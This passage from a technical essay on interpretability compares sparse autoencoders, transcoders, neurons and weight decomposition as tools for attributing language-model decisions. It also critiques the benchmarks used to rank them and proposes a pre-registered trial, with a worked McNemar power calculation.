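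But transforms make attribution harder. A transform has no fixed output direction, so one can't compute a single weight between it and a later feature. Lindsey and colleagues instead use SAE features as the nodes of a graph and label each edge with the transforms that carried it. They describe these graphs as more unwieldy than transcoder graphs, and the role of some transforms remains unclear.

### Whether it matters if the predictions are right

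Some researchers consider an unfaithful circuit a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. On this view, the Boolean example would be more convincing if the CLT's outputs differed from the model's on inputs other than 1 and −1.

The opposing view is that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. One program could multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both would give the same answer for every pair of numbers, but a description of how the first works would be wrong about the second. People who use a CLT want to know how the model solved a task, and they can't learn that from perfect reconstruction alone.

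The hand-written lookup features show how hard it can be to settle this with new inputs. Together, the four features for the true inputs give the same answer as the model on all inputs between −1 and 1, not just the 16 in the training data, so a researcher who tried values such as 0.5 would find no difference. They differ from the model only outside that range. For example, if a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 0, then e is 2 and the model's i is 1, but all four lookup features are 0.

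Changing something inside the model reveals the difference. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to zero changes the model's answer from 1 to 0. In the CLT's circuit, the answer doesn't depend on e, so the circuit predicts that it will stay at 1. An attribution is a claim about what would happen if one changed an internal feature, so this attribution is wrong even though every output matches on this input.

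Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder's functions have a different form from the network's own, so it is hard to relate an explanation to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing. They say this makes it difficult to change a model's behaviour precisely by editing its weights, or to predict how the model will behave on a different kind of data.

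Their alternative divides the weights themselves into parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Here u_c and v_c are vectors. As few of these parts as possible should matter on any one input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. Training includes an adversarial search for the partial removals that change the output most. This is a much stricter test than checking that the output stays the same when all the unnecessary parts are removed together.

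The method keeps the network's own nonlinearities, so it can't add a new ReLU for a repeated input as Olah's transcoder did. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it trades off sparsity and reconstruction better than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders do, and is similarly interpretable. They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. So far they have decomposed only a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on models as large as those that already have transcoders.

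## What tests could show that one attribution method is better

SAEs, transcoders, neurons and weight decomposition have each outperformed alternatives on some measure. Most of these measures don't test whether changing a feature has the effect that its attribution predicts, so a method can score well on several of them and still give the wrong reason for a decision.

### Reconstruction and loss increase

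A low reconstruction error shows that the features together reproduce most of the vector, but not that they match the model's own concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial vectors with 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and L0.

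When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A BatchTopK SAE, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

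An FVU of around 0.3 is poor for an SAE, so these results don't show that an SAE with an FVU of 0.1 would be equally wrong. But Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap on *SynthSAEBench* with SAEs that reconstructed better. A TopK SAE with 20 active features and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 89 percent of the variance, but their average similarities to the true directions were 0.64 and 0.49, respectively.

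Loss increase is closer to what an attribution needs, because it weights each error by its effect on the model's predictions. The way researchers report it can hide a large effect, though. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, use the share of the loss recovered:

(H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the model's normal loss, H_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the vector. Suppose these are 2.5, 3.0 and 12.5 nats. The SAE then recovers 95 percent of the loss, but this score is high because replacing the vector with zeros increases the loss so much. The reconstruction still adds 0.5 nats to the normal loss, so the model typically gives the correct token only about 61 percent of its former probability.

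A loss increase of zero doesn't rule out a wrong mechanism. On the Boolean problem, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output by looking up the answers.

### SAEs with random parts

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what an SAE that learned less would score. To find out, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with some weights restricted. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, so all the SAE can learn is when to use each one. With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns the directions and thresholds. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

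The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. The editing test copies feature activations from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one feature | Probing accuracy, five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
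| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. I think this is too strong, because they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Over three training runs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

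The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can turn its features a long way towards real concepts. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given concept. With a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting value, the editing score fell to 0.681 and one-feature probing accuracy fell to 0.637.

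Still, a one-feature probing accuracy of 0.69 is not evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, because an SAE with random directions can reach it. Researchers should report how far a method scores above such a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, but the same baselines would work for those too.

### Interpretability scores

A high interpretability score means that someone who reads a feature's description can tell roughly when the feature is active. The usual test is fairly easy. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model had to separate 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 random ones. Suppose a feature responds only to "lion" but its description is "animals". Few random texts mention animals, so a model using that description would sort nearly every text correctly, even though the description wrongly implies that the feature responds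 to "tiger".

The score also covers only what activates a feature, but an attribution is about what the feature does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether one predicts the other. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure usefulness, they steered each model by adding a feature's direction to its residual stream as it wrote. A language model then judged whether the text contained the feature's concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

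They compared the two rankings of the SAEs with Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about 0.30, meaning that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for SAEs with about 50 active features. It was slightly negative for those with 520 or more, though this could be due to chance.

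Many features barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by about 50% over the best earlier selection method, and steering performance no longer correlated with interpretability.

Steering differs from attribution, since a feature can contribute to a decision at its normal strength and still produce poor text when researchers amplify it. But if descriptions predict the effects of features this weakly, a higher interpretability score can't show that one tool finds the causes of decisions better than another.

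### Probing

A successful probe shows that the features contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed with a feature that doesn't represent the concept, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with neurons and two-word phrases.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features make better probes than the original vectors do. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline was on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its accuracy on test data, then repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data.

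With plenty of data from Gemma 2 9B, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when there were few examples or when one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, plain logistic regression on the original vectors did better than SAE probes.

These tasks start from a concept someone has already named, but a main reason to use SAEs is to find concepts nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested this, and found that SAE features revealed misleading cues and wrong labels in some datasets, but that simple methods without an SAE found similar problems. Anyone who claims that attributions uncovered a hidden cause should therefore show that a simpler method would have missed it.

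### Differences too small to measure

Karvonen and colleagues ran eight kinds of test on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, all on the residual stream. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on several tests of whether features separate concepts. Better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean better results on other tests.

Two of the tests are based on SHIFT, the method that removed gender features from a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off the features most associated with a bias and measures how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Both tests are closer to attribution than probing is, because they measure the effect of removing features.

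Unfortunately, these tests don't work well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE. With 50 features switched off, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features switched off, SAEs scored worse on SCR and TPP the longer they had trained. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true concepts in artificial data, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on SCR.

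The other tests were more stable but did poorly at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the versions more clearly than expected by chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several scores, a different version did best for each random start. The result of comparing one SAE with one transcoder could easily depend on the random start too.

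Apart from reconstruction, the most reliable test was probing on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. But neither reconstruction nor probing measures whether an attribution is correct.

### Circuit faithfulness

High circuit faithfulness shows that the chosen nodes can produce the behaviour when all other nodes are fixed at replacement values. A method can achieve it with large error nodes that nobody can interpret. The choice of replacement values can also affect which circuit looks better.

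In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits also gives the model's answer more often on new prompts. The circuits were made of the model's own parts, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. The two circuits in each pair were the same size and came from the same automatic method. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts, the more faithful circuit did worse in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. For one method, using average values instead, as Arora and colleagues and most work on feature circuits do, raised the share from 24.4 to 46.2 percent.

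The suggested cause is that the replacement values change the inputs to the parts inside the circuit, so those parts behave differently than in the whole model. Geng and colleagues restored some of the original values outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the ranking of 96 pairs, although they tried up to 50 sets of values for each.

When the replacement values came from other prompts, the misranked circuits differed by only about one or two percentage points on average. The measure of agreement also requires replacing everything outside the circuit, so the experiment shows that two reasonable scores can conflict, but not which circuit is closer to the mechanism. A small lead in faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

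Scoring circuits of only one size can mislead too. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. One score is the area under the resulting curve, and the other is the area between the curve and 1. A faithfulness of 1.3 raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second. The second is better for explaining a decision because it requires a circuit to include the parts that push against the model's answer.

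*MIB* also keeps a private test set, which for one task contains names that appear in none of the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes entries to the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and dropping parts with unstable effects improved the circuits. These circuits typically consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the results don't compare SAE features with transcoder features. A second part of *MIB* tests which units, including SAE features, let researchers change one concept inside the model. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector, and a method that learns from examples of the concept did best.

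### Predicting interventions and recovering known units

The most direct test of an attribution is whether it predicts what happens after an intervention, but the result depends on which effect is predicted. Li chose the SAEs, texts, intervention sizes and error measure before evaluating any predictions, and found that the corrected graph predicted later features better but the model's output worse. A test of explanations for model decisions should therefore score predictions of the output.

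The size of the intervention also matters. When Li reduced a feature's activation by only 10 percent, few features switched on or off at the next layer, and both graphs had small errors. Such mild changes can't separate a good method from a mediocre one, but very strong changes can put the model in states that never occur on real text.

Checking whether a method recovers known units, as in the *Sparse Transformer* experiment, is the only test that compares features with the truth. It works only for models that researchers have built or trained in a special way, and which method does best can depend on the scoring. On *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs were best at activating on the right inputs. Korznikov and colleagues, using other training settings, found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions worst of four designs.

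### A fair trial

A trial could avoid most of these problems by comparing SAEs, transcoders and neurons on the same MLP layers of one model, using the same set of decisions. For each decision, every method would produce an explanation of the same length, for example ten labelled units and ten numbers. Equal L0 wouldn't guarantee equal length, because an SAE explanation may also need a separate slope for each connection between features.

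The interventions should be the same for every method, so researchers shouldn't remove each method's own features. They could replace the vector at one token with the vector from another prompt. In the Dallas example, they could swap in the vector for "Oakland" after a certain layer and check whether the model still answers "Austin". For each method, a language model would read the explanation and the change, written in that method's units, and predict the result.

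Error terms have to count against the method. With gradient-based attributions from an SAE, the contributions of the features, plus that of the error, always add up to

∇m · (x_new − x_old)

where m is the score for the answer and x the vector. This total doesn't depend on the SAE. If the prediction could use the error term, an SAE with random features would do exactly as well as a trained one. The prediction should therefore use only the units listed in the explanation.

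Researchers need to tune each tool separately, with the same amount of compute and on prompts that are not part of the test, unlike in the comparisons on GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They should also train each tool from several random starts, perhaps five.

The trial needs three controls. The first is an SAE and a transcoder with frozen random parts. The second is the plain neurons, with as many units as the other methods. The third is the language model's prediction without any explanation, since the prompt alone might be enough to predict the outcome.

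Before seeing any results, researchers should publish the list of interventions, the definition of a changed answer and the statistical test. Some prompts should be unlike the training data, with unusual spelling or rare names, and should be scored separately.

### How many interventions the trial needs

Suppose method A predicts 160 of 200 interventions correctly and method B predicts 140. These invented results break down as follows:

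| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 120 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 20 |

The 140 cases where both methods were right or both were wrong don't help to separate them. If the methods were equally good, the other 60 would split about evenly. McNemar's test compares the actual split with an even one:

χ² = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

This gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a split this uneven would be rare if the methods were equally good. The estimated lead is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.5 to 17.5.

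With a quarter of the data, A alone would be right in 10 cases and B alone in 5. Each method's accuracy would stay the same, but χ² would be 1.67 and the p-value about 0.2. The exact version of the test is safer for such small numbers and gives 0.3. Many studies of circuits use a few dozen prompts or fewer, which is not enough to detect a lead of this size.

The calculation assumes that the 200 cases are independent. If they were ten interventions on each of 20 prompts, and all ten came out the same way for each prompt, there would be only 20 independent cases. Only A would be right on four prompts and only B on two, giving a p-value of about 0.4. The test also compares two particular dictionaries, so a claim about SAEs and transcoders in general would need the same lead to appear when the dictionaries are retrained from different random initializations.

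Accuracy also depends on how often the answer changes. If it changed in only 60 of the 200 cases, someone who always predicted "no change" would be right 140 times, as often as B. Interventions that change the answer about half the time would make a better test.

### Which results would favour which tool

The results would favor SAEs if their explanations predicted the output best with the error terms excluded, especially on unfamiliar prompts. That would mean their features describe what the model uses and the slopes between features are accurate enough.

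Transcoders should have their clearest advantage when an explanation made on one prompt is used to predict the effects of interventions on another, because their weights are the same for every prompt. If they did better only on the original prompt, the fixed weights would have added little. For cross-layer transcoders, the test should include interventions on intermediate steps, because a graph that skips a step predicts a different effect there from the one the model shows.

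A tie between neurons and the trained tools would favour neurons, because they need no training and leave no error in the MLP layer's output. If the random controls also tied with the trained tools, the explanations would not be helping, and the predictions would probably be based on the prompt.

Researchers have already carried out several parts of this trial separately:

| Part of the trial | Study | What it compared |
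|---|---|---|
| Same layers and training set-up for both tools, at equal sparsity | *DifFRACT* | SAEs and transcoders, on reconstruction |
| Same circuit task, at many circuit sizes | Arora and colleagues | Neurons and SAE features |
| Plain neurons as a control | Shabalin and Piotrowski | Neurons and transcoders |
| Random controls | Korznikov and colleagues | Trained and partly random SAEs |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Li | Two ways of predicting from SAE features |
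| Private test data with unseen names | Mueller and colleagues | Methods for finding circuits |

None of these studies compares predictions from all three tools on the same interventions. *Gemma Scope 2* provides the SAEs and transcoders for such a comparison. The random controls would not take much compute, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU.
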